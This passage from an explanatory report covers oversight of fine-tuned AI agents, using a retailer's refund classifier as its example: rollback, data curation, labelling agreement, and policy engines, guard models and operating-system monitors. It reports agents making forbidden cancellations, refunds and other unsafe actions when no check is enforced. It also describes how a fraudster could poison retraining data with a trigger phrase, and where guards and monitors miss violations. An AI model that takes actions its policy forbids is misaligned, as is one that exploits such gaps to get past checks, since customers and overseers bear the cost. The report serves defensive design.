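LoRA makes rollback fairly easy if the retailer has kept the previous adapter and can still run the base model it was made for. The harness should restore the whole approved combination, including the old prompt. Staff also need a trigger for rollback, such as a jump in the share of categories they correct, and someone with the authority to act on it. Rollback does not fix claims the faulty version has already sorted, but staff can find and recheck them if the log records which version handled each claim.

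Repairing the faulty model is appealing because it keeps the new skill. One method in *SafeTune* blends the trained weights with safer ones. It took under five seconds and restored most of the lost refusals without reducing medical accuracy. Hahm and colleagues added automatically selected text to the prompt of their fine-tuned Gemini agent. Refusals rose from 3% to about 70%, while success on harmless coding tasks fell from 84% to 79%.

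Another quick fix, retraining the model on a few good examples, is less convincing. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. The model seemed to recover after just 40 sound examples and to resist a second round of bad advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could go wrong again. In an incident, it is safer to roll back to an earlier version before attempting a repair. A repaired model is a new version and needs the full set of tests before release.

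A new base model also requires a new release decision, because an adapter corrects one particular set of weights. Domingues and colleagues found that side effects varied widely across eight models, so they may be very different on the new model even if the retailer retrains on the same approved claims. If an outside provider hosts the model, the retailer should find out how long the old version will remain available, because it can't roll back to a version that has been withdrawn.

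### When fine-tuning reduces the need for review

Fine-tuning can make an agent much better at a narrow task. Hahm and colleagues found that it raised the Gemini agent's average success rate on harmless coding tasks from 51% to 84%. They did not measure whether the agent succeeded on every run, or test whether a better prompt could have achieved the same gain. Fine-tuning may plausibly make agents more consistent than prompting does, but these results do not establish that.

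If a retailer's own repeated tests show greater consistency, that consistency can save review time. For example, two classifiers might each get 5% of 10,000 monthly claims wrong. The first makes its mistakes at random, so reviewers can't tell which claims to check. The second is always wrong about orders that arrive in several parcels, which make up 5% of claims, and always right about the rest. Tests can reveal that pattern before release, and the retailer can then send those 500 claims to a person and only spot-check the other 9,500. But if the test set contains no such orders, the second classifier will repeat the same mistake 500 times a month.

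Lighter run-time review is reasonable when the agent can return only categories from a fixed list, can look up only the order in question, and is followed by a check that can catch a wrong category before any money is paid. Side effects of fine-tuning on untrained behaviour then have few ways to cause harm. This does not apply to an agent that chooses among many tools or writes freely to customers, however well it performs on its trained task. Even for the narrow classifier, lighter review is reasonable only while live claims resemble the tested ones. When the retailer starts selling a new kind of product or fraudsters change their stories, reviewers should check a larger sample until new tests cover those cases.

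## How the curation of labelled data affects reliability

A fine-tuned agent learns from its examples whether or not they are correct. If the retailer's staff have filed late parcels under "suspected fraud" for years, a classifier trained on their decisions will probably do the same. Curation means choosing, labelling, cleaning and documenting those examples, and it does not delay live claims.

### Deciding what the labels mean

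In the retailer's past records, a claim filed under "fraud" is one that somebody rejected as fraud, and some of those customers were honest. Before anyone labels new examples, the retailer has to decide whether "fraud" means proven fraud, reasonable suspicion or "do not pay yet", since each definition would produce a different training set from the same claims.

The annotation guide, which contains the instructions labellers follow, should list the evidence that justifies each label and include worked examples of borderline cases, such as a customer who reports three missing parcels in a month from a building with known thefts. It also needs a "cannot tell" option. Without one, labellers have to guess, and nobody can later distinguish their guesses from firm judgements.

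Labellers should normally see the same information as the agent. Suppose an employee rejected a claim after a phone call with the courier. The classifier sees only the customer's message and the order history, so the example teaches it to reject other claims that look similar, including honest ones. The retailer can either give the agent access to the courier's records or label the claim "cannot tell".

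### Labelling a sample twice

A guide that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. The usual test is to have two people label the same claims without consulting each other. Simple percentage agreement can flatter them, because two people who choose "valid" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the labellers label 200 refund claims. Both choose "valid" for 120 claims and "fraud" for 40. Each also chooses "fraud" for 20 claims that the other labels "valid". They agree on 160 of 200 claims, so pₒ is 0.80. Each chooses "valid" 70% of the time and "fraud" 30%, so pₑ = 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. Kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52, which means the labellers achieve roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

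Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose the two labellers agree that 186 claims are valid and two are fraudulent, and disagree on 12, six in each direction. Agreement rises to 94%, but kappa falls to about 0.22. The lower score is informative because at least one labeller suspected fraud in 14 claims, but both did in only two. A supervisor who saw only the 94% would think the fraud labels were reliable.

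Labellers can agree and still be wrong. In the first example, at least one person must be wrong about each of the 40 disputed claims, so the 400 labels contain at least 40 errors, but kappa sets no upper limit on the number of errors. If the guide wrongly tells labellers to treat every claim without a photograph as fraud, two careful people will follow it and agree perfectly.

An experienced person should settle the disputed claims and write down the reasons. If 25 of the 40 depend on the same question, such as whether a missing receipt is suspicious, the guide has a gap. The team should answer the question in the guide and relabel any earlier claims it affects. Keeping both original labels is also useful, since claims that careful people label differently are good candidates for escalation when the agent is live.

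### Four ways in which training data can be wrong

Faults in training data affect an agent in different ways, and a method that finds one kind may miss another.

| Fault | Example in the refund data | Likely effect on the agent | Best way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A labeller sometimes clicks the wrong category | Less certain answers, mainly in rare categories | Second labels on a sample |
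| Systematic error | The guide treats claims without photographs as fraud | The same wrong rule, applied consistently | Expert review and customer appeals |
| Missing coverage | No orders that arrived in several parcels | Unpredictable answers on those orders | Comparison with live claims |
| Poisoning | Someone plants examples that link a phrase to "valid" | Normal behaviour until the phrase appears | Records of who added what |

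Random labelling errors do limited damage when categories are common. Suppose labellers flip 10% of labels between "valid" and "fraud" at random. For a type of claim that is always valid, the model learns to give "valid" a probability of about 0.9, so it still picks the right answer. But if only 200 of 10,000 training claims are fraudulent, the flips leave 180 of them in the "fraud" category alongside 980 honest claims, so about 84% of its examples are wrong. It makes sense for a second person to check every label in a rare category, and only a sample of the rest.

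More labelled data reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not of systematic errors, because the extra examples repeat the same mistake.

Missing coverage is harder to notice because every label in the set may be correct. Reviewers have to look for gaps, for instance by counting the training claims for each product type, language, payment method and delivery pattern, then comparing those counts with last month's live claims.

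Poisoning is deliberate, and the attacker may not need access to the retailer's systems. If the retailer retrains every month on claims that its agents have approved, a fraudster could submit several small, believable claims that contain the same odd phrase. Once those claims enter the training set as "valid", the phrase might help a larger claim get approved. The number of planted examples needed depends on the model and the training. Average accuracy can remain unchanged, and ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase, as with the trigger word in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

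### Cleaning the records

Duplicates are the simplest fault to remove. If a customer sends the same complaint four times, that event gets four times its proper weight in training. Software can find exact copies and flag near-copies, but a person should look at large clusters before deleting them, because 50 almost identical claims from different accounts may be evidence of organised fraud.

Other faults pass a format check. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) damaged 42% of a pool of about 40,000 examples in which a model has to call the right software function for a user's request. Some of the damage was easy to see, such as a missing argument. In other cases they replaced an argument with a different plausible value, or swapped the user's request for another that used the same function. In the refund case, the equivalent would be a correctly formatted record for the wrong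 order.

They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on up to 16,000 examples at a time. A random sample from the damaged pool gave an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 81.7% for clean data. Seven frontier models, acting as curators, tried to repair the pool without being told what was wrong with it. Over about ten rounds of cleaning, training and testing, their best data sets reached average accuracies of 80.8–82.0%. The repair was less complete on a hidden test from another source, where the curated data gave 57.3–59.4%, compared with 55.2% for the random sample and 60.2% for the clean data. Automated cleaning can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost to bad labels, but this experiment used short, single-turn examples and random damage, which is easier to find than damage done by an attacker.

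Trajectories have an extra problem because each step depends on what the tools returned. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, found public training examples in which an agent ran broken code yet received a correct result, or ignored an error and invented the answer. An agent trained on such records may learn to ignore what tools return. Yan and colleagues re-ran the code in an isolated environment and discarded every trajectory that failed or gave inconsistent results. The main experiments varied the later reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much this cleaning contributed. The check is still sensible, and the retailer could do something similar by comparing the order lookups in old trajectories with its database as it stood at the time.

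Cleaning data can also do harm. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten 6,196 trajectories of agents that answer questions about images. In one version, a language model chose which middle steps to delete. In another, a language model marked which steps supplied facts to later ones, and software then removed the dead ends. The table shows average accuracy over four tests.

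| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Original trajectories | 48.4% |
| Steps deleted on a model's judgement | 44.3% |
| Dead ends removed using the map of dependencies | 50.0% |

Training gave no benefit when a model judged which steps to delete from the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that some deleted steps had supplied facts that later steps still cited, so the agent learned to state things without a source. The careful method's gain of 1.7 points is small for tests with about 1,100 questions in total, although the method also cut the average number of messages per question from 24 to 16.

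Even careful pruning of a refund agent's training trajectories needs a human check. An agent that looks for an earlier refund and finds none may never mention the lookup again. A dependency map could then show the lookup as a step that no later step relies on, and removing it from thousands of examples would teach the agent to skip a control that the retailer needs. A person should list the mandatory checks before software shortens any trajectories.

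### Splitting, balancing and recording the data

The retailer should set its test claims aside after removing duplicates and before changing the mix of categories. It should keep each customer's claims together in either the training set or the test set, since the classifier could otherwise score well by recognising customers from the training data. Testing on claims from a later month than the training data is also useful, because it resembles how the agent will be used after release.

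A test set loses value each time people use it to choose between versions. In another part of *AutoDataBench*, the seven models curated data for a search system. They had access to the scores on five tests, while Yuan and colleagues kept five others hidden. All seven beat a random selection of data on the visible tests (averages of 36.2–40.5 against 34.4) but did worse than it on the hidden tests (26.2–30.2 against 31.1). The model with the best visible average had the worst hidden one. Data organised by a human expert improved both scores, so the loss was avoidable. The retailer needs one test set for everyday development and another that it uses only for release decisions.

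Balancing means changing how often each category appears in training, usually because a rare one has too few examples to learn from. The retailer might repeat fraud examples or collect more of them until fraud makes up half the training set. If only 2% of live claims are fraudulent, the trained model will flag fraud far too often. It can give an ordinary-looking claim a 50% probability of fraud when the real probability is 2%. The team has to correct those probabilities or raise the threshold for flagging a claim, and check the result on a test set with the same proportion of fraud as live claims.

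Each example needs a provenance record of where it came from, who or what labelled it, which version of the guide applied and what anyone changed later. If a labeller misunderstood the rules, the team can then find and recheck that person's work without starting again. If an account proves fraudulent, the team can withdraw every claim it contributed. The records also make later audits of the data possible.

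### More examples or better ones?

Labelling budgets force a choice between collecting more examples and improving existing ones. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied this choice using 67,074 recorded attempts by agents to fix software bugs, 48% of which succeeded. Han scored the successful attempts on four features: how rarely the agent repeated an action that had just failed, how few steps it took, how varied its actions were and how much it used the tools' output. Han fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with LoRA adapters in 16 configurations.

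Models of this size solve only about 1% of the usual bug-fixing tasks, too few to compare training sets. Han therefore measured the loss, where lower is better, on trajectories held out from training. The table compares training on randomly chosen trajectories with training on those with the highest quality scores. One test set contained only high-scoring trajectories, and the other was a random selection of the rest.

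| Training trajectories | Random choice, high-scoring test | Best-scored choice, high-scoring test | Random choice, ordinary test | Best-scored choice, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.474 | 0.470 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 1,000 | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| 2,000 | 0.387 | 0.373 | 0.394 | 0.394 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut the loss by about 13% with either method. Choosing the best-scored trajectories instead of random ones made a difference of less than 1% at those sizes, too small to distinguish from chance. Keeping only the successful attempts did not help either. At 2,000 trajectories, the quality gap on the high-scoring test grew to 3.6%, which was statistically significant. Han reads this as an early sign that quality matters more as the data set grows.

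The last two columns give a reason for doubt, because selecting training data by quality made no difference on ordinary trajectories, even at 2,000 examples. The study used the same score to select both the best training data and the high-scoring test set, so the model may simply have learned to imitate the style that scores well. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Han estimates that detecting a 0.7% difference would take about 2,800 test trajectories per set, and each set had 200.

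None of the 16 trained configurations produced a single well-formed tool call, meaning a request in the structured format that the surrounding software expected. Han attributes this to the training data, in which such calls made up at most 3% of the agent's turns, and ordinary commands and file edits made up most of the rest. Han did not test this explanation by adding more calls. In a related test, the models often reached a 300-token limit before taking any action, so the limit may also have contributed. The best model cut the loss by 59% but still could not make a well-formed tool call, so a supervisor who saw only the loss would have approved an agent that could not do its job.

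*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from careful selection. Its method, STITCH, first discards trajectories that a simple statistical model rates as unpromising. A language model then scores the rest piece by piece, so that training can concentrate on the useful parts. The team trained on 752 Python trajectories and compared the results with those of a common alternative, fine-tuning on attempts that an automatic filter has accepted. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, averaged over three runs.

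| Model | Before training | Ordinary filtering | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 230 billion | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7, 355 billion | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

The 30-billion-parameter model gained most, partly because it wrote runnable commands more often after training. The two largest models gained about two points, and ordinary filtering slightly reduced their scores, although differences that small may be noise. A strong model may have little to learn from routine successes.

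These results conflict with Han's less directly than they seem to. The CodeArts team measured how many tasks larger models solved and selected useful parts within trajectories, while Han measured loss on a small model and selected whole trajectories with a cruder score. The CodeArts team also compared filtering methods rather than data set sizes, so its results do not show that 752 good trajectories would beat 5,000 equally good ones.

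The retailer can find out which problem it has by training on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labelled claims and testing each version. If errors are still falling at 2,000, more examples will probably help. If they have levelled off, the team should read the claims the agent gets wrong and look for bad labels or missing claim types.

Another way to get more data is to reuse failures. An agent asked to find a supplier below a price limit may have compared seven suppliers correctly and found none that qualified. Its trajectory fails the original request but is a good example for a different one. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, used GPT-4o-mini to write the new request and a second model, from the Qwen family, to check that the trajectory fulfilled it. The method turned 3,000 failed web trajectories into 2,144 training examples for about $3. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 17.8% of 200 held-out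 tasks when trained on successes alone and 26.5% when the relabelled failures were added.

Ding also measured how label quality affected the agent's success rate. When two different models had checked the new labels, people judged 2.9% of them invalid and the agent's success rate was 26.5%. With one model, the figures were 5.9% and 25.7%, and without the rule that rejects low-confidence labels, they were 15.0% and 22.3%. Using a second model therefore raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. The drop in invalid labels from 5.9% to 2.9% could be due to chance, because it rests on about ten bad labels in a sample of 169 and four in a sample of 137, though a second benchmark showed a similar drop.

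Training on the larger data set worked better than training on successes alone, even with 15% bad labels. Part of the advantage came from an extra training step that Ding used only with the relabelled data, but the result still suggests an agent can tolerate some noise when the additional examples cover new situations. It does not suggest that an agent can tolerate systematic errors, which more data would reinforce.

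### Labels from experts and labels from models

Several cheap labels can replace an expert one if labellers make independent mistakes. If each labeller chooses between two labels and mislabels 20% of claims, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of five about 6%. Majority voting no longer works when the labellers all lack the same knowledge. If none of them can tell damage in transit from damage by the customer, asking ten people instead of one will not help.

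A few expert labels are therefore most useful where the cheap labels are likely to share a mistake. An expert can write the labelling guide, settle disputes and label the test set, while less specialised staff label the straightforward claims. None of the trajectory experiments above compared expert labels with cheap human ones, and most scored "quality" with a formula or a model judge, so the case for experts rests more on the reasoning about shared mistakes than on those results.

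Labels written by models are cheaper still, but they carry over the habits of those models. Yan and colleagues found that many older examples came from weaker models that needed tools for simple questions. Training a stronger model on these examples teaches it to make unnecessary tool calls, so the team removed any example whose question their base model answered correctly without tools in all eight attempts. More worryingly, the harmful intent behind Dixit's generated records affected the trained model even after the harmful steps were gone.

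A second opinion from the same model adds less than one from a different model. In Ding's experiment, using one model twice left 4.4% of labels invalid, compared with 2.9% for two different models. Those samples were small too, but the direction of the difference is expected, because a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes. Two models from different companies can still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar text.

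Filters also throw away good data. Human reviewers found that more than a third of the labels rejected in Ding's experiment were valid. If a filter rejects unusual but honest refund claims more often than typical ones, the remaining data will include too few of the unusual claims, even though its quality appears to have improved. People should read a sample of what the filter rejected as well as what it kept. If they find six errors in 200 accepted labels, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 6%, and the retailer can decide whether that is good enough for the task.

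### When the test labels are wrong

Mistakes in test labels directly change what supervisors believe about an agent, even though similar mistakes in training labels may have little effect on the agent itself. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-category test are wrong at random. An agent that judges 98% of claims correctly will score about 93%, and a perfect one will score 95%, so a rule requiring 96% for release would block both. Public tests also contain errors, such as the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench.

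Labelling errors distort an agent's measured performance more when they fall in rare categories. Suppose a test contains 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent, and labellers have wrongly marked ten honest claims as fraud. An agent that catches all 20 frauds and clears the ten mislabelled claims will appear to miss a third of all fraud. A supervisor might respond by setting the agent to flag more claims, which would delay refunds to more honest people.

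The worst case is a mistake that appears in both the training and the test labels. If the guide wrongly treats claims for orders sent in several parcels as fraud, and these are 5% of all claims, an agent that has learned the mistake will score 100%, while one that handles those claims correctly will score 95%. Based on these scores, the retailer would release the wrong version. The same can happen when one model writes the labels for both sets. Independent evidence, such as successful appeals by customers, is most likely to expose the mistake.

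Teams often look for bad test labels by rereading the claims on which the agent and the label disagree. This is efficient, but correcting one of those labels can never lower the agent's score. Teams should also reread a random sample of claims on which the two agree, to find mistakes they share. After correcting any labels, they need to rescore the previous version of the agent as well as the new one. Otherwise the new version may seem to have improved when only the labels have changed.

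## Agents bound by an enforced policy

The retailer's policy engine can stop a particular bad payment if it has the right rules and information and every payment goes through it. Better training data only makes an agent's mistakes less frequent.

### The policy function

In the notation of Kaptein and colleagues, the policy function is:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including registered facts such as its purpose and owner. P is its path so far, and s\* is the proposed action. Σ is the shared state, a record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is a probability of violation, although in practice most rules return only 0 or 1.

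The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later. The engine can keep a few running facts, such as whether a person has approved the payment, and update them as the agent works instead of rereading the whole path at every step.

When several rules apply, the engine combines their results into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

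v = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − πⱼ)

If ten rules each return 0.1, v is 0.65, so the engine may block an action that no single rule would have blocked. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so a fact that triggers two rules is counted twice.

The framework is conceptual and has no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company that makes the engine they describe as an example. The engine's scores are severity ratings, and nobody has yet checked them against actual violation rates.

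### Two permitted actions that break a rule

Suppose the retailer offers a replacement or a refund for a damaged item, but never both. A customer reports a broken $60 blender. The agent is allowed to order replacements and pay refunds. It orders a new blender, then proposes a $60 refund.

Ordinary access control is a special case of the policy function that ignores the path, the details of the action and the shared state. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permissions and 1 if it is not. Both actions here are on the list, so the customer gets a blender and $60. The retailer could remove the permission to pay refunds, but that would also block every legitimate refund.

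A path-dependent rule returns 1 if the agent proposes a refund and its path already contains a replacement for the same order, or if it proposes a replacement after a refund. In the first case, the engine allows the replacement and blocks the refund. If a separate warehouse agent ordered the replacement, the paying agent's path does not include it, so the rule has to check the shared state. Kaptein and colleagues warn that violations can go undetected if the shared state updates with a delay while many agents run at once.

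*Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that tracks the path in this way. Before each tool call, the harness queries the engine, which determines whether the call is permitted given the calls already completed. After an allowed call, the harness sends the engine the result, and the engine updates its state. If the engine rejects a call, it returns a message identifying the condition the call failed, so the agent can try a compliant alternative.

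A policy engine does not bind an agent that can choose whether to consult it. If the retailer's prompt says "check with the policy engine before paying", the agent will usually do so, but nothing forces it to. The policy is enforced only if the payment system rejects every payment the engine has not allowed. An engine that reads logs afterwards can detect a bad payment but cannot prevent it, though this may be the only option when an outside company runs the agent and shares only its logs.

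### What each kind of check can see

An organisation can put a check in code at the tool call, in the operating system, or in a guard model. Different evidence is available in each place, so each check tends to produce different errors.

| Check | What it can examine | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Code at the tool call | The proposed call and any records the code can look up | Applies a wrong or missing condition the same way every time |
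| Operating system | Files, running programs and network connections | Stops harmless work that matches a broad rule, and cannot judge meaning |
| Guard model | The conversation, tool results and policy text it receives | Misjudges some cases, especially with incomplete information |

Code at the payment step is the natural choice for the blender case, because the rule depends on two records in the retailer's database. The operating system could detect a connection to the payment service, but not that the refund duplicated a replacement. A guard model might infer the duplication from the conversation, but it would cost more and be less certain.

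### When blocking an action raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where blocking actions left fewer tasks unfinished. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The cancellation tool in these tasks will cancel any existing reservation, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

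Researchers wrote four checks in code to enforce an agent's policy. The most useful one read the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken, and rejected any cancellation that the policy did not allow. With the checks in place, the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed on all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

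The gain makes sense because a forbidden cancellation makes the final database wrong, whatever the agent does next. If the check rejects the cancellation, the database stays intact and the agent learns what was wrong. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the check handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16. The check relied on the airline's records, so the false information didn't affect it.

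Most of the improvement came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a check rejected something. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero. They also wrote and tested the checks on the same set of tasks, which may have inflated the results.

The checks varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it rejected a call, while a baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse invalid changes, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when checks were added. That drop could be due to chance, although a coding error that blocked valid retries explains much of it. If a tool can enforce a rule itself, it is usually simplest to put the rule there.

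Enforcement does not always improve task success. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. Without enforcement, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. With enforcement they made none, but their task success did not change significantly. How much enforcement improves success presumably depends on how often forbidden actions cause tasks to fail.

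Code checks also take little compute. In *NOMOS* by Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), a model translates a written policy into rules once, and ordinary code then applies them in microseconds. Yu and colleagues also rebuilt a rival system that consults a model about every change to a record. It needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened them by 74% on average.

The NOMOS engine reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. It also reduced the total number of record-changing calls on the airline tasks from 353 to 116.

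### Enforcement in the operating system

Agents that write and run programs are harder to check at the tool call, because one request can set off many actions. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moved the check into the operating system, which handles every file, program and network connection on the machine. Its engine labels files and programs and passes the labels on as data moves between them. This lets it enforce rules about order, such as "do not commit code until the tests have passed since the last edit".

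The evaluation of ActPlane used 38 rules from real software projects and 190 recorded sessions, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. It compared ActPlane with three baselines: a language model that judged each tool request, a pattern matcher, and a system that tracked data between tool calls. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the baselines detected 34–40%. The baselines did about as well as ActPlane on violations visible in the tool request, so the difference came mainly from what each system could observe.

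When ActPlane's feedback included the broken rule and how to comply with it, the agent corrected itself in 97.7% of the detected cases, compared with 31.4% when it received only a generic error message.

ActPlane wrongly disrupted 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, compared with 24–28 for the baselines. Almost all of these errors came from overly broad rules. A model had translated the projects' written instructions into the rules. One round of revision raised detection to 94.7%, but the revisions used evidence from the sessions ActPlane had missed, so new violations would probably be harder to catch.

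A separate test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without enforcement. Some of the 28 misses were harmful chat messages, which can't be identified at the operating-system level. Enforcement added little processing time, between 1.9% and 8.4% depending on the work and the number of rules.

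### Guard models and longer procedures

Some rules require an understanding of the conversation, such as whether the customer has agreed to a change. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to apply such rules. The system first turns the written policy into a flow chart. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model reads the conversation, finds the first required step that is still missing and instructs the agent to do it.

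The table compares PolicyGuide with ToolGuard, which turns a policy into code checks on individual tools, and with PolicyGuard, in which a model checks each proposed change. The results are from 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4 as the agent. About half the tasks involved a request the agent should refuse, and the rest involved a change it should make.

| System | Average success | Success on forbidden requests | Success on permitted changes | Success on all four runs |
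|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 64.0% | 86.5% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| ToolGuard | 57.5% | 96.9% | 21.2% | 52.0% |
| PolicyGuard | 71.0% | 100% | 44.2% | 58.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 77.5% | 97.9% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

With ToolGuard, the agent became better at refusing forbidden requests but completed only half as many permitted changes as with no guard. A retailer that counted only violations would have seen this as a clear improvement. PolicyGuide did well on both kinds of task, although with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent it only tied with PolicyGuard on all four runs. The ToolGuard comparison covers a single domain and was run by PolicyGuide's developers.

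PolicyGuide's largest gain was on telecom support, where success on all four runs rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. PolicyGuard reached only 20.2%. More than half of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. Many of those steps change no record, so a check that runs only when the agent proposes a change comes too late to help.

This guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation, so 10,000 refund claims a month would cost $4,000. It is also mostly advice. If the checking model fails, the conversation continues without it, and Kang and colleagues say the guidance should not be the only control on high-stakes actions. PolicyGuide therefore does not meet Kaptein and colleagues' standard for enforcement, even though it outperformed ToolGuard's code checks on this test.

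Other guard models have been less successful. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 airline and retail conversations, with forbidden changes in 11.1% of those without a guard. Adding a small model to check each change did not reduce them significantly. In the cases Im traced, the summary given to the guard left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the guard rejected valid requests. Only one of the three setups blocked a change if the guard still objected after two corrections, which may also help explain the weak result.

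Im also asked models to judge finished conversations, including 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The standard judge passed at least 10 of the 11, and the strongest model passed six. When the strongest model also received the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

Guards often balance these two kinds of error poorly. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a guard tested on 125 difficult or ambiguous actions could catch every dangerous one only by flagging almost every safe one. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested 30 model setups on whether an action should go ahead. The setups held back 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded but allowed only 1.0% of those that should have waited. Shang and colleagues found that training a guard on the organisation's own rules can reduce both kinds of error, though it does not eliminate them.

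### Does enforcement remove the need for people?

For a narrow rule, software that blocks forbidden actions can almost replace human monitoring. If code reliably stops a second refund on the same order, no one needs to look for double refunds on that order by hand. But the guarantee covers only the rule as written, so someone still has to watch the agent. LeanGuard's count of zero forbidden calls, for example, refers only to calls that its own Lean policy forbids, so it cannot show whether that policy left something out.

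Suppose the retailer starts selling gift cards and its rules don't cover refunds on partly spent ones. The engine will allow a full refund and log no violation. Someone has to notice the gap, probably by reading a sample of allowed payments. Engines that check actions can also miss things the agent should have done. If the refund agent never proposes a refund that a customer is owed, the engine has no payment to check. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) addresses this problem with a guard trained to find unfulfilled obligations.

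Some rules are also hard to turn into software checks. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 coding projects and found that ActPlane's approach could cover 45% of them. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, which other software may be able to check, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or tone. About three-quarters of the rules that software could in principle check needed information about the project or the current task to be precise.

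People may disagree about what a rule means. In Im's study, two people, one of them Im, read the same policies and judged whether agents had complied. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.31) even after they had met to agree on a criterion. A policy engine can apply either reading consistently, but someone has to choose which one it applies.

An engine also depends on the facts it receives, as the incomplete records in PhantomPolicy showed. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that a customer has agreed. However, NOMOS cannot establish that a customer's photograph shows the blender they bought. If the retailer's rule is "refund damaged goods", a person may still have to decide whether the goods are damaged.

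Blocking legitimate actions also creates work. In a simulated bank, NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the customer had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also stopped payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. The loss of legitimate work was far greater in a simulated Slack workspace, where correcting one rule stopped all 15 of the attacks that had succeeded in 105 attempts but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a set of formal monitors that caught most attacks but raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

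Even a low error rate can fill a review queue with legitimate payments. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly payments would break a rule, and the engine catches 95 of them but also wrongly stops 3% of the other 9,900. It stops 392 payments in total, and 297 of them, about three in four, are legitimate. If nobody reviews the stopped payments, the customers owed legitimate payments don't get their money. The five bad payments that get through don't appear in the queue.

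Faults in the engine are especially serious because the engine repeats them on every case. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn policies into rules, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer had structural defects. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have begun. A stronger model did not solve the problem, and produced a rule that would have refused every call in the airline tasks.

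Automatic checks found those defects before the rules went live, but a well-formed rule can still have the wrong meaning. In a telecom test, the policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues discovered the mistake by applying the rule to past conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This method requires past conversations, and when a rule is triggered often, a person still has to decide whether the rule or the agents' behavior is wrong.

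People also have to decide what happens when the engine fails. Reddy and colleagues let an action proceed if a check crashed, which avoids needless blocks in an experiment. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a failed engine should block every action if regulators require its guarantees. Blocking is the better choice for refunds because a late refund usually does less harm than a wrong one, but staff then have to restore the engine and process the delayed payments.

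## Does the kind of agent settle how much oversight it needs?

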